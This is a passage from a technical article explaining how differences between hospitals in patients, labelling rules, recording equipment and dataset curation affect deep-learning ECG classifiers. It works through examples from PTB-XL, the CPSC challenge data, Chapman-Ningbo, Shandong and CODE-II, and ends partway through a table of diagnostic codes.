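# Differences between hospitals in ECG datasets and what they do to deep-learning models

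## How ECG models learn from hospital records, and the ways hospitals differ

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to look for irregular rhythms, faults in the heart's electrical conduction, heart attacks and many other conditions. ECGs are cheap enough that hospitals have built up very large archives of them. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks on these archives to propose diagnoses from ECGs.

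Hospitals differ in their patients, the number of ECGs they contribute, the machines they use and their rules for recording diagnoses. A model trained at one hospital may therefore do worse at another. It may also look better than it is if it has learned to recognise which hospital an ECG came from. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a model has to compare the hospitals, test the model across them and explain the result.

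### From a trace to a probability

For a standard ECG, a technician puts ten electrodes on the patient's limbs and chest. The machine derives twelve voltage signals from them, called leads, which show the same heartbeat from different angles. A normal beat produces a small bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers, the atria, activate, then a sharp spike (the QRS complex) when the lower chambers, the ventricles, activate, and then a broader wave (the T wave) as the ventricles recover. A recording usually lasts ten seconds, so at 500 measurements per second, the twelve leads produce 60,000 numbers.

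A diagnostic label, such as "normal ECG" or "atrial fibrillation" (a disordered rhythm of the atria), is an interpretation attached to a recording and not necessarily a fact about the patient. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes where the labels on 21,837 German ECGs came from. A cardiologist wrote the first report for 67% of the recordings and the ECG machine's software wrote it for 31%; the rest had none. The curators turned each report into codes from a list of 71 statements, several of which can apply to one ECG. The report's wording determined the confidence assigned to each diagnosis: 15% for "cannot rule out", 50% for "probably" and 100% for "consistent with". In some cases, a second cardiologist then changed the codes.

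Other labels come from outside the ECG. An ultrasound scan, for example, measures the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a network can learn to predict from the ECG trace whether that share is low. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish the two kinds of label by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing the trace could change a cardiologist's reading, because the trace causes that label, but not the ultrasound result, because there the disease causes the trace.

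Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe a typical training procedure in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They harmonised 103,438 ECGs from China, the United States and Germany (the five-source collection) and trained several models to predict 17 labels. For their neural networks, they resampled every recording to 250 measurements per second, cropped or padded it to 4,096 points (about 16 seconds) and rescaled the voltages to lie between 0 and 1. One network, a residual network, slides short filters along the signal. The filters in its first layer span 15 points, or 0.06 seconds, and each responds strongly where the signal matches a particular shape. Eight blocks of further layers combine those responses. The network also shortens the signal at several stages, so a seven-point filter in a deep layer covers far more time than seven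 points of the original signal.

The network outputs one number z for each label, and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns each z into a probability separately. One ECG can therefore have a high probability for two diagnoses at once.

Before training, these probabilities are worthless. Training compares each one with the label y (1 if present, 0 if absent) through a cost, the binary cross-entropy:

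cost = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is present, the loss, a measure of prediction error, is 0.11 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. An optimiser calculates how the average loss would change with each of the network's weights, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the training set many times. Nothing in this procedure refers to the heart, so the network can learn any feature of the signal that lowers the loss. This includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without reflecting the disease, such as traces of the recording site.

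Newer systems add a training stage before this one. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes transformers and foundation models as the dominant approach. Researchers first train a foundation model on very many ECGs, mostly unlabelled, for instance by having it predict masked stretches of signal. They then adapt it to a particular diagnosis with a much smaller labelled set. Those labels still come from particular hospitals and reflect their habits.

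### Internal tests, external tests and the AUROC

A site is a hospital, clinic network or study cohort that contributes ECGs. When a dataset merges ECGs from several contributors, each one is usually called a "source". A source can itself combine several hospitals. For example, one of the five sources in Leinonen and colleagues' collection pools ECGs from eleven Chinese hospitals.

In an internal test, researchers score the model on patients held back from the training sites. They have to divide the data by patient, not by recording. In PTB-XL, 2,127 patients have more than one ECG, and splitting by recording would put some patients' ECGs in both the training and the test data. In an external test, the patients come from a site that contributed nothing to training. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*,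 also count a different time period or setting as external, so a published "external validation" may use data from the same hospital some years later.

Both tests are usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients with a low ejection fraction, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three patients without one. There are six ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly and gets one wrong, because the positive patient who scored 0.4 ranks below the negative patient who scored 0.6. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

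The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would not change it. Doubling the number of healthy patients, with the same scores, would not change it either, because ten of twelve pairs would be correct instead of five of six. Calibration measures whether a score of 0.4 means a 40% risk, and positive predictive value measures what share of the patients flagged by the model are really ill.

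Models with the same internal AUROC can perform differently on external data. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a review, reports a study in which Yagi and colleagues trained models on patients from different regions to detect weak pumping of the left ventricle. The models from Massachusetts General Hospital and Keio University Hospital both had an internal AUROC of 0.914, but their external AUROCs were 0.905 and 0.856, respectively.

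### A hospital as a probability distribution

Each hospital has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of ECG signal X and label Y occurs there. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of machine-learning benchmarks, treats the training data as a mixture of these distributions, weighted by how much data each hospital contributes. A new hospital therefore has a weight of zero. In the five-source collection, the weights run from 6% to 42%.

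The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

In the left-hand split, P(Y) is how common the condition is, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of ECGs among people with and without it. In the right-hand split, P(X) is the distribution of ECG traces, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the label given the trace. A network estimates P(Y | X) as it holds in its training data.

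P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y) describe the same hospital, so a change to a factor in one usually changes the factors in the other. Suppose a pattern in the trace is eight times as common in people with a low ejection fraction as in people without. Where 5% of patients have the condition, someone with the pattern has it with probability 0.05 × 8 / (0.05 × 8 + 0.95), or 30%. Where 20% have it, the probability is 67%. P(Y | X) more than doubles even though P(X | Y) is the same in both places.

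### Four kinds of shift, and the disease spectrum

**Prevalence shift**, which machine-learning papers usually call label shift, is a difference between sites in how common a condition is, when the ECGs of people with the condition look the same at both sites and so do the ECGs of people without it. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In the five-source collection, atrial fibrillation appears in 22% of the ECGs from the eleven pooled Chinese hospitals and 3% of those from Shandong Provincial Hospital. This would be a pure prevalence shift if the ECGs of people with and without atrial fibrillation each looked the same in both sources.

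**Demographic shift** is a difference in patients' age, sex or other background. The Shandong patients are 50 years old on average and those of the eleven pooled hospitals 63, so the mix of traces, P(X), would differ even if every reader and machine were the same. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Castro and colleagues, who call it population shift, argue that a model can be used on the new patients without adjustment if the label depends on the image alone, the model is flexible enough, and its training data cover those patients. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the disease causes the trace. For instance, a high body mass index can thicken the heart muscle and also alter the ECG directly. If the share of heavy patients changes, P(Y | X) generally changes too,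 and only a model that receives body mass index as an input stays valid.

In one of their simulations, a model that wasn't given the patient characteristic as an extra input performed worse than chance once a group that made up 40% of the training population made up more than 80% of the new population. This set-up was harsh because the disease raised the signal in one group and lowered it in the other. In a milder simulation, leaving out the characteristic barely reduced performance. Adding it can also make a model worse if it merely happens to accompany the disease in the training data.

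**Annotation shift** is a difference in how two sites would label the same ECG. When the signal passes too slowly from atria to ventricles, the Shandong dataset has only the label "prolonged PR interval", while the other four sources together also use "first-degree AV block". P(Y | X) changes here because the labelling rule differs. But P(Y | X) can also differ between sites whose cardiologists would agree on every trace, as the calculation with the 5% and 20% hospitals shows. Establishing an annotation shift therefore requires having both sets of readers label the same ECGs, or comparing their written rules.

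**Acquisition shift** is a difference in recording machines, filters, sampling rate or duration. For example, an ECG machine picks up mains hum at 60 Hz in Atlanta and 50 Hz in Berlin, regardless of the state of the patient's heart. Acquisition shift changes P(X | Y). *ADAPTOOD* (2026), a paper on adapting pretrained ECG models, classifies it the same way but calls it "sensor shift". Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz report that even foundation models, despite their size and pretraining, can suffer catastrophic drops in performance at sites with different machines unless developers standardise the preprocessing.

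The **disease spectrum** is the range of severity among people with a condition, and of other illnesses among people without it. A heart-attack centre sees large, fresh infarctions that distort the trace, while a general practice sees small, old scars that barely change it. This also changes P(X | Y), but because the patients differ, not the equipment. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) compares two simulated populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. In the population where many people had results close to the diagnostic cut-off, the test correctly identified 85% of people with the disease and 95% of those without it. Where the two groups' results were further apart, the figures were 98% and 99%.

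Spectrum and prevalence also tend to change together, since places where few patients are ill often see milder cases. Researchers therefore need to check whether a difference between hospitals is a pure prevalence shift rather than assume it is.

### Why "failed to generalise" is not a diagnosis

As a hypothetical example of how these differences add up, a team trains a model to detect low ejection fraction at Riverside hospital and then uses it at Hillview hospital.

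| | Riverside (training) | Hillview (external test) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | heart clinic, mean age 61 | general practices, mean age 74 |
| Share with the label | 20% | 5% |
| Severity | often severe | mostly mild |
| Rule for the label | ejection fraction of 35% or less | ejection fraction of 40% or less |
| Recorder | keeps frequencies up to 150 Hz | removes those above 40 Hz |

The AUROC falls from 0.83 at Riverside to 0.67 at Hillview, and several differences between the hospitals could each have caused this, as patients A to E from the earlier example show. If D has an ejection fraction of 38%, D is healthy by Riverside's rule and ill by Hillview's, so with the same five scores the model now ranks four of six pairs correctly, which gives 0.67. The AUROC is also 0.67 if Riverside's rule still applies but Hillview's filter removes detail from B's trace and lowers B's score from 0.4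 to 0.2. Replacing B with a milder case who scores 0.2, or E with a healthy 80-year-old who scores 0.5, has the same effect. The lower prevalence at Hillview is the only difference that could not have caused the fall alone, though it would still raise the share of false alarms among the patients the model flags.

The right response depends on the cause. If the hospitals' labeling rules differ, the model may be working as well as before, and the two hospitals need to agree on a cut-off. If the filters differ, the team may be able to fix the problem by processing Riverside's recordings the same way as the other hospital's and retraining. Mild disease may leave less in the trace for the model to detect.

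Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give a similar hypothetical example involving a sepsis model. Investigators tried importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble those at the new hospital, but it helped little. The two hospitals used different monitors, so the measurements needed to be calibrated instead. They also write that several shifts at once are "more common than not in healthcare". According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), some corrections that work for acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift, so knowing that two datasets differ is not enough to choose a correction.

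The patients' ages, the spread of ejection fractions, the cut-off and the filter settings would settle the matter at Hillview. The AUROC doesn't include any of them, and the team could have collected them all before running the test.

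## Compare the hospitals' patients, recording counts and diagnoses, and trace why they differ

A site profile is a table with a row for each site and columns for patients' age and sex, the numbers of patients and ECGs, the share of ECGs with each label, the care setting, the dates and the machines. The table is quick to fill in but takes longer to explain, because a diagnosis can be common in a hospital's data for reasons that have little to do with how ill its patients are.

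### What to put in the profile

Each dataset's original release is the best starting point, because merged versions lose information. PTB-XL's release has columns for the patient identifier, recording site, device and date. Leinonen and colleagues took four of their five sources, including PTB-XL, from a 2021 competition whose files have no patient identifiers, so they couldn't check those sources for repeat recordings. The fifth source, Shandong, has identifiers, and they found 132 ECGs in it whose recordings were identical to another's.

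A comparison should count patients and ECGs separately, over the same data. In the five-source collection, the Georgia source appears to have 15,738 patients but only 10,344 ECGs, presumably because the patient count includes people whose ECGs the competition's organisers kept back for testing.

The profile needs the spread and range of ages as well as the mean. The youngest Shandong patient is 18, while three of the other sources include children under three. A minimum of exactly 18 usually means that the dataset excluded children. The spread affects test results. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025) compares ECG cohorts from several countries. A model trained to predict age on patients of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC) in Boston had an average error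 of 7.9 years there but 5.8 years in UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers. The middle half of ages spans 26 years at BIDMC and 12 years in UK Biobank, so even guessing the same age for everyone would have given a smaller error on the volunteers.

A hospital's profile should include its recording dates and machines, even when its files look like another hospital's. Wagner and colleagues describe PTB-XL recordings from 1989 to 1996, whereas the Shandong ECGs date from 2019 and 2020. Both datasets offer 500 measurements per second, but the PTB-XL machines took 400, and the curators interpolated to reach 500. Within PTB-XL, staff recorded height and weight more often in the early years, and the share of machine-written reports rose towards the end. A site whose practices changed like this needs a separate row for each period.

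### Measuring a difference

Age in years and prevalence in per cent are on different scales, so comparing them takes a common unit. The standardised difference divides the gap between two sites by their typical spread. For a quantity such as age it is

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √[(SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2]

where SD is the standard deviation. For a share, such as the proportion of ECGs with a label, it is

d = (p₁ − p₂) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2]

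In the five-source collection, the CPSC source, which pools the eleven Chinese hospitals, has the oldest patients, with a mean age of 62.69 years (SD 18.67). Shandong has the youngest, with a mean age of 49.66 (SD 15.51). The difference of 13.03 years is about three-quarters of the combined standard deviation, √[(18.67² + 15.51²) / 2] = 17.16 years, so d = 0.76.

A significance test would be a poor substitute for the standardized difference, d, because with thousands of ECGs almost any difference is statistically significant. The Georgia patients are on average 1.25 years older than the German ones, which is about six times the standard error, but d is only 0.08. Epidemiologists often treat a d of 0.1 as the point above which a difference deserves attention. That convention comes from comparing groups of patients in treatment studies, and it doesn't predict how much a model's accuracy will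 drop.

### The five-source collection

The percentages below come from counts published by Leinonen and colleagues. An ECG can carry several labels, so the rows don't add up to 100%. Sinus rhythm means the heart's natural pacemaker sets the beat, and sinus bradycardia is a slow sinus rhythm. In atrial flutter, a rapid electrical circuit drives the atria. Right bundle branch block is a delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle.

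| | Chapman-Ningbo (China) | CPSC (China) | Georgia (US) | PTB (Germany) | Shandong (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs included | 43,814 | 6,110 | 8,892 | 21,348 | 23,274 |
| Share of collection | 42% | 6% | 9% | 21% | 23% |
| Mean age (SD) | 58.2 (19.6) | 62.7 (18.7) | 60.8 (15.5) | 59.6 (17.0) | 49.7 (15.5) |
| Men | 56% | 57% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Sinus rhythm | 19% | 15% | 20% | 85% | 72% |
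| Sinus bradycardia | 38% | 0.7% | 19% | 3% | 12% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 4% | 22% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Atrial flutter | 18% | 0.9% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Right bundle branch block | 1.5% | 30% | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The proportions of men and women are similar in every source, and the mean ages are within five years of each other except in Shandong. The labels differ much more: the standardised difference in sinus rhythm between PTB and Chapman-Ningbo is 1.79, more than twice the largest standardised difference in age. Comparing only age and sex would therefore make four of these sources look much the same.

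Some of the figures can't reflect the patients' actual diagnoses. The table has no right bundle branch block in the German data, but Wagner and colleagues list 542 ECGs with the complete form of it in PTB-XL. The Chapman-Ningbo column has a similar problem. *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the data from the Shaoxing hospital, which make up about a quarter of that source, and counts 1,780 patients with atrial fibrillation and 445 with atrial flutter. The merged source also has exactly 1,780 cases of atrial fibrillation, but 8,060 of flutter. The Ningbo hospital would then have contributed some 34,500 ECGs with no atrial fibrillation and 7,615 cases of flutter, which is normally the rarer of the two. Differences in naming are a much more likely explanation than differences in patients,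 so the labels need checking before anyone interprets the counts. The 72% for sinus rhythm in Shandong is partly an estimate, since Leinonen and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in that label for abnormal ECGs.

More than 70% of the five-source collection comes from China, and every source has more men than women. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,735,269 ECGs that a public telehealth network in Brazil collected from 2,093,807 adults between 2019 and 2022. Women make up 59% of these patients, compared with 44% in that collection (d = 0.31) and 61% in the older CODE cohort that Khattak and colleagues used. The mean age in CODE-II is 53.6, half of the ECGs are normal, and only 1.9% show atrial fibrillation.

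### How a large site dominates training

When a team pools its sites and trains on all the ECGs together, the loss that the optimiser lowers is an average over sites, weighted by their size:

pooled loss = Σ (nₖ / N) × lossₖ

Here nₖ is the number of ECGs from site k and N is the total. In the five-source collection, the largest source, Chapman-Ningbo, has a weight of 0.42, and the smallest, CPSC, has 0.06. If a change to the network lowered the loss by 0.01 at Chapman-Ningbo and raised it by 0.06 at CPSC, with the other sources unchanged, the pooled loss would change by −0.0042 + 0.0035. This is a slight decrease, so the optimiser would make the change. An improvement at Chapman-Ningbo can outweigh harm up to seven times as large at CPSC.

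Each site's share of the data varies by label. Chapman-Ningbo supplies 95% of the atrial flutter labels in the collection, so a network learns what flutter looks like almost entirely from that source. CPSC supplies 6% of the ECGs but 49% of those labelled with right bundle branch block. Because a site with few ECGs overall may have most of the examples of a rare condition, a profile should give each site's share of the positive cases for every label.

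Recent foundation models have the same imbalance on a larger scale. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on 9.2 million ECGs from eleven datasets in five countries. By the paper's counts, 8.2 million of these (89%) come from the Brazilian telehealth network, while the five Chinese datasets together contribute less than 1%. The number of datasets and countries therefore gives little idea of what the model was mostly trained on.

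A team can instead give every site the same total weight. Each CPSC recording, along with any mistakes in its labels, would then count about seven times as much as a Chapman-Ningbo recording.

### How repeat recordings weight the sickest patients

Hospitals differ in how often they record the same person. Khattak and colleagues assembled 5.2 million ECGs from four cohorts, using only patients with more than one ECG:

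| Cohort | Patients | ECGs | ECGs per patient | Share of all patients | Share of all ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIDMC, Boston | 127,041 | 1,106,886 | 8.7 | 10% | 21% |
| Vanderbilt, Nashville | 252,306 | 1,412,012 | 5.6 | 21% | 27% |
| Zhongshan Hospital, Shanghai | 420,956 | 1,560,551 | 3.7 | 34% | 30% |
| CODE, Brazil | 424,577 | 1,123,903 | 2.6 | 35% | 22% |

Boston and Brazil contribute almost the same number of ECGs, although Brazil has more than three times as many patients. This table excludes patients who had only one ECG. In the full BIDMC cohort, they are a third of the patients but account for only 5% of the recordings. Recordings are less concentrated among patients with several ECGs in PTB-XL, where these patients are 11% of the total and account for 23% of the recordings.

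Doctors tend to order more ECGs for patients they are worried about, so counting by ECG makes a hospital's patients look sicker. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 900 have one ECG each, and 5% of them have a low ejection fraction. The other 100 have ten ECGs each, and 40% of them have a low ejection fraction. The prevalence is 85 in 1,000 (8.5%) by patient, but 445 in 1,900 (23%) by ECG. A network trained on every recording is trained at the 23% prevalence, and 400 of the 445 recordings with a low ejection fraction come from the same 40 people.

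The evidence for this pattern in real cohorts is mixed. At BIDMC, patients with several ECGs are older than patients overall (58.0 years against 55.6), which fits the pattern. In the Shanghai data, patients with several ECGs are younger than those in a separate sample of 50,000 recordings (52.1 against 54.6). When Abreu and colleagues recounted CODE-II using only each patient's first ECG, the labels' relative frequencies stayed about the same. Repeats probably matter most at hospitals like BIDMC, where patients come back many times, but checking this requires counting labels both across all recordings and with one recording per patient.

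Teams can limit the effect by keeping one ECG per patient or by dividing each ECG's weight by the patient's number of recordings. Keeping only the first ECG introduces a different bias, because it often comes from early in an illness. Khattak and colleagues' pretraining method draws one random pair of ECGs from each patient in every pass through the data, so a patient with thirty recordings counts no more than a patient with two. Repeats also occur within a single visit. The Brazilian clinics usually record two to four consecutive tracings per visit, and Abreu and colleagues train on up to four of them as separate inputs, so a visit with four tracings counts four times as much as a visit with one.

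### Tracing a gap to its cause

Atrial fibrillation has the most striking gap in the five-source table that could reflect real differences between patients, at 22% for CPSC and 3% for Shandong. Several steps between a city's population and a dataset can each widen or narrow such a gap. Working backwards from the dataset is easiest because the last steps are the best documented.

Finally, when Leinonen and colleagues merged the datasets, they dropped ECGs that had none of their 17 chosen labels. This removed 41% of the CPSC recordings, 10% of Shandong's and 3% of Chapman-Ningbo's. Atrial fibrillation was one of the 17 labels, so every ECG with it stayed in. Before the filter, 1,374 of 10,330 ECGs at CPSC (13%) and 675 of 25,770 at Shandong (2.6%) had atrial fibrillation, a fivefold gap. The filter alone widened that gap to nearly eightfold.

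Atrial fibrillation is a disease of older people. In the Shaoxing data, patients who have it are 73 years old on average, and those in sinus rhythm are 54. CPSC's patients are 13 years older than Shandong's, so we would expect some gap in prevalence. To measure how much of the gap is due to age, we can calculate the prevalence within age bands at each hospital and apply both sets of rates to the same mix of ages. For example, if 1% of patients under 60 and 8% of older patients had atrial fibrillation at both hospitals, the prevalence would be 3.1% at a hospital where 30% of patients are over 60 and 5.2% at one where 60% are. At those rates, even a hospital with no patients under 60 would reach only 8%, so age alone could not produce CPSC's 13%.

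The remaining difference could come from how the CPSC organisers chose their recordings. They assembled most of the data for a 2018 competition in which programs had to recognise nine classes of ECG, so they needed enough examples of each class. The share of right bundle branch block, 30% or 18% before the filter, is also hard to explain if the recordings came from an ordinary stream of patients. The names of the eleven hospitals are not public, so outsiders can't settle the question by checking what kind of hospitals they are. A team using the data should record selection as the likely cause and avoid using the 22% as an estimate of how common the condition is in any hospital.

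### Setting and referral

CODE-II reports why its patients had an ECG, which helps show how the care setting shaped the dataset. A nursing technician, usually at a local health centre, records the ECG and sends it over the internet to a cardiologist. About 73% of the examinations were elective and 25% urgent. The most common reasons were routine check-ups and chest pain, followed by checks before surgery. These reasons fit the large share of normal ECGs. They may also help to explain the large share of women, since women under 60 were the largest group for every reason given, though the data don't show why more women than men went for an ECG. Location matters too, since Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, is common in some of the Brazilian states that the network serves, and 1.1% of CODE-II's patients report having it.

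The type of institution is a weak guide to how much disease a dataset contains. Hospital datasets are often described as having more cardiovascular disease, and Khattak and colleagues describe BIDMC, Vanderbilt and PTB-XL this way, classing them as secondary care. But at Shandong Provincial Hospital, 60% of the included ECGs are normal, a larger share than in the Brazilian network. These categories can also hide why people had an ECG. Khattak and colleagues list UK Biobank under primary care, yet its participants are volunteers whom no doctor had referred, with barely more than one ECG each.

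*The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* (Polcwiartek, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) describes 11.95 million ECGs from 2.49 million people. Hospital wards and outpatient clinics supplied 97% of them and ambulances the rest, with none from general practices or private clinics. One of Denmark's five regions supplied 36% of the ECGs and another only 8%. The share of the population with an ECG in the cohort in a given year rose from under 1% in 2000 to 11% in 2021, so a change in how common a diagnosis is over those years may simply reflect which hospitals had joined. The cohort doesn't include the reasons for the ECGs, so a researcher can't separate a check before a knee operation from an investigation of chest pain.

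### Who gets the confirming test

Labels that come from outside the ECG, such as a low ejection fraction, add a further step, because only patients who had the other test can have a label. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients. Each has recorded ECGs from 10,000 people, of whom 300 have a low ejection fraction. At the first, doctors order an ultrasound scan for 1,500 people and find 240 of the 300. At the second, they order one for 4,000 people and find 280.

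| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 3% | 3% |
| Patients with a scan | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Low ejection fraction among those scanned | 240 (16%) | 280 (7%) |

In their datasets, the disease would appear more than twice as common at the first hospital. The patients without the disease would differ too. At the first hospital, doctors had a fairly strong reason to scan them, and many will have other heart problems that alter the ECG. A model trained there learns to tell one group of cardiac patients from another, with few healthy people in its training data.

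Some labels exist for only some of a hospital's patients. In EchoNext, a US dataset with 82,543 ECGs from 36,286 patients, the labels are findings from heart ultrasound, so people who never had a scan can't appear. MIMIC-IV-ECG, which comes from BIDMC, has about 800,000 ECGs, but Coppola and colleagues could use only 5,577 of them, from 4,595 patients, to test predictions of clinical deterioration. These come from emergency department visits with an ECG within 90 minutes of arrival. A profile of all 800,000 ECGs would describe the patients in that test poorly, so each task needs its own profile of the patients who have its label.

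### Curators who choose, balance and exclude

The Shaoxing dataset shows how much a research purpose can make a dataset's patients differ from the general population. Zheng and colleagues built it to study heart rhythm disorders, with one ten-second ECG from each of 10,646 patients. Only 17% have a normal sinus rhythm. Another 17% have atrial fibrillation, about 24 times the 0.71% prevalence they cite for Chinese adults aged 35 and over. Hospital patients are sicker than the public, which explains some of the excess, but the paper gives no rule for how patients were chosen, so it is impossible to say how much.

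The effect of curation is easier to isolate in CODE-II, because its smaller sets come from the same telehealth network. The public subset has 15,000 patients, chosen to cover a wide range of diagnoses. The test set has 8,475 patients from audited cases, also selected to include rare diagnoses.

| | Full CODE-II | Public subset | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 59.1% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| Mean age | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.5 |
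| Normal ECGs | 49.9% | 44.1% | 40.1% |
| Patients reporting Chagas disease | 1.1% | 2.1% | 14.4% |

The network, the diagnostic categories and the reporting system are the same in all three columns. Choosing patients by diagnosis unintentionally changed the sex ratio, probably because many of the women had come for routine checks and had normal ECGs. Chagas disease is thirteen times as common in the test set as in the full data. A researcher with only the public subset and the test set might think they came from two different regions of Brazil.

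Such choices matter beyond the individual datasets because researchers keep using the same few. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 28 methods for learning from ECGs and found that 25 had been tested on PTB-XL, the 2018 CPSC data or the Chapman-Ningbo data. Most evidence about which method works best therefore comes from datasets with label mixes like those in the five-source table.

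Even exclusions that look routine can also change a dataset. The Danish team removed recordings that were shorter than ten seconds, had fewer than 500 measurements per second, or were rated as poor quality by their software. Rules like these disproportionately exclude recordings from older machines and from patients who can't lie still, and those patients are unlikely to be a random sample. A simple check is to compare the age, sex and diagnoses of the patients whose ECGs were excluded with those of the rest.

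### Checking published profiles, and writing one down

Published figures for the same dataset often disagree, even on patients' sex, so copying a site's profile from an earlier paper is risky. Wagner and colleagues report that 52% of PTB-XL's patients are men, and their files code men as 0 and women as 1. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* gives 47.5% men. *Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* also gives 47.5%, and its figures for men in three other sources, between 43.6% and 46.3%, are close to the shares of women that Leinonen and colleagues report. Someone probably read the 1s as men, in which case an analysis of fairness between the sexes would attach each result to the wrong group.

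To protect privacy, PTB-XL records the age of everyone aged 90 or over as 300. Leinonen and colleagues give a mean age of 59.6 for their German source, while Khattak and colleagues give 62.4 for PTB-XL. Fewer than 300 uncorrected codes among PTB-XL's 21,799 ECGs would be enough to produce that gap. The *Demographic-aware* paper discarded patients over 95 as probable data-entry errors. In PTB-XL, that rule removes every patient aged 90 or over.

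Original papers also contain errors. Zheng and colleagues report a mean age of 51.2 for all the Shaoxing patients, but averaging the mean ages for each rhythm, weighted by the number of patients, gives 59.2. Their text also reports 3,889 patients with atrial fibrillation, but their table lists that number for sinus bradycardia. Recalculating the profile from the files takes an afternoon and would catch all of these errors.

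The reasons hospitals' patients differ are harder to find than the counts, because someone must have recorded them. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts while adapting a general questionnaire about datasets for healthcare. Most complained of scattered or missing background information, subjective labels and unclear rules about who was included. One said, "Some hospitals require referrals, some are teaching hospitals", and an outsider may not know what that implies for the patients. The general questionnaire already had 574 citations, but few researchers had filled one in, and interviewees said that people get little credit for doing so.

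Documentation is still uneven. Abreu and colleagues report the reasons for the ECGs, their urgency and the grounds for exclusion, but the Danish cohort has no recorded reasons. Where the information is missing, the team's best option is to ask someone who worked at the hospital at the time. They can ask who could order an ECG, whether healthy people came for check-ups, what led doctors to order the confirming test, and which recordings never reached the archive. The answers should go into the profile next to the numbers, along with the dataset's release version, since counts can change between releases. PTB-XL originally had 21,837 ECGs, and later releases have 21,799.

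## Check that a diagnosis means the same thing at every hospital

In the five-source collection, 85% of the German ECGs are labelled "sinus rhythm" and only 19% of the Chapman-Ningbo ECGs are, mostly because the two sources use the label differently. In the Chapman-Ningbo data, a slow sinus rhythm is usually labelled "sinus bradycardia" and a fast one "sinus tachycardia" instead. Counting these labels and sinus arrhythmia (a sinus rhythm with uneven timing) as sinus rhythm raises the shares to 96% for the German data and 79% for Chapman-Ningbo, assuming no ECG has more than one of the labels. This shrinks the gap from 66 points to about 17.

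Harmonising the labels, so that each finding has the same name at every site, can remove gaps like this one.

### List every code at every site

SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary that gives each clinical term a number. The organisers of the 2021 competition that supplied four of the five sources translated each hospital's diagnoses into approximate SNOMED CT codes, as Reyna, Sadr and colleagues describe in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*. The organisers did not correct for other differences in labelling. According to ECGBench's catalogue page *PhysioNet CinC Challenge 2021*, the competition's 88,253 public recordings use 133 codes. The organisers scored only 30 of these codes, and 6,287 recordings have none of those 30.

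The list has to include the unscored codes, because a finding can be recorded under a similar code that isn't scored. Hudak (2021), in *Labels*, a thread on the competition's forum, asked why 700 CPSC recordings with extra beats from the ventricles had the unscored code "ventricular ectopics" and not the scored code for premature ventricular contractions. The organisers answered that each database used its own vocabulary, or just free text, and that they had to decide how to map them. Anyone counting only the scored codes would find no such beats in the main CPSC set.

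The counts below come from Reyna and colleagues. A zero next to hundreds or thousands elsewhere is the first thing to look for.

| | Shaoxing | Ningbo | CPSC (both parts) | Georgia | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 10,247 | 34,905 | 10,330 | 10,344 | 21,837 |
| Right bundle branch block | 454 | 195 | 1,858 | 542 | 0 |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 0 | 1,096 | 113 | 28 | 542 |
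| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 0 | 1,374 | 570 | 1,514 |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 7,615 | 54 | 186 | 73 |
| Left axis deviation | 382 | 1,163 | 0 | 940 | 5,146 |

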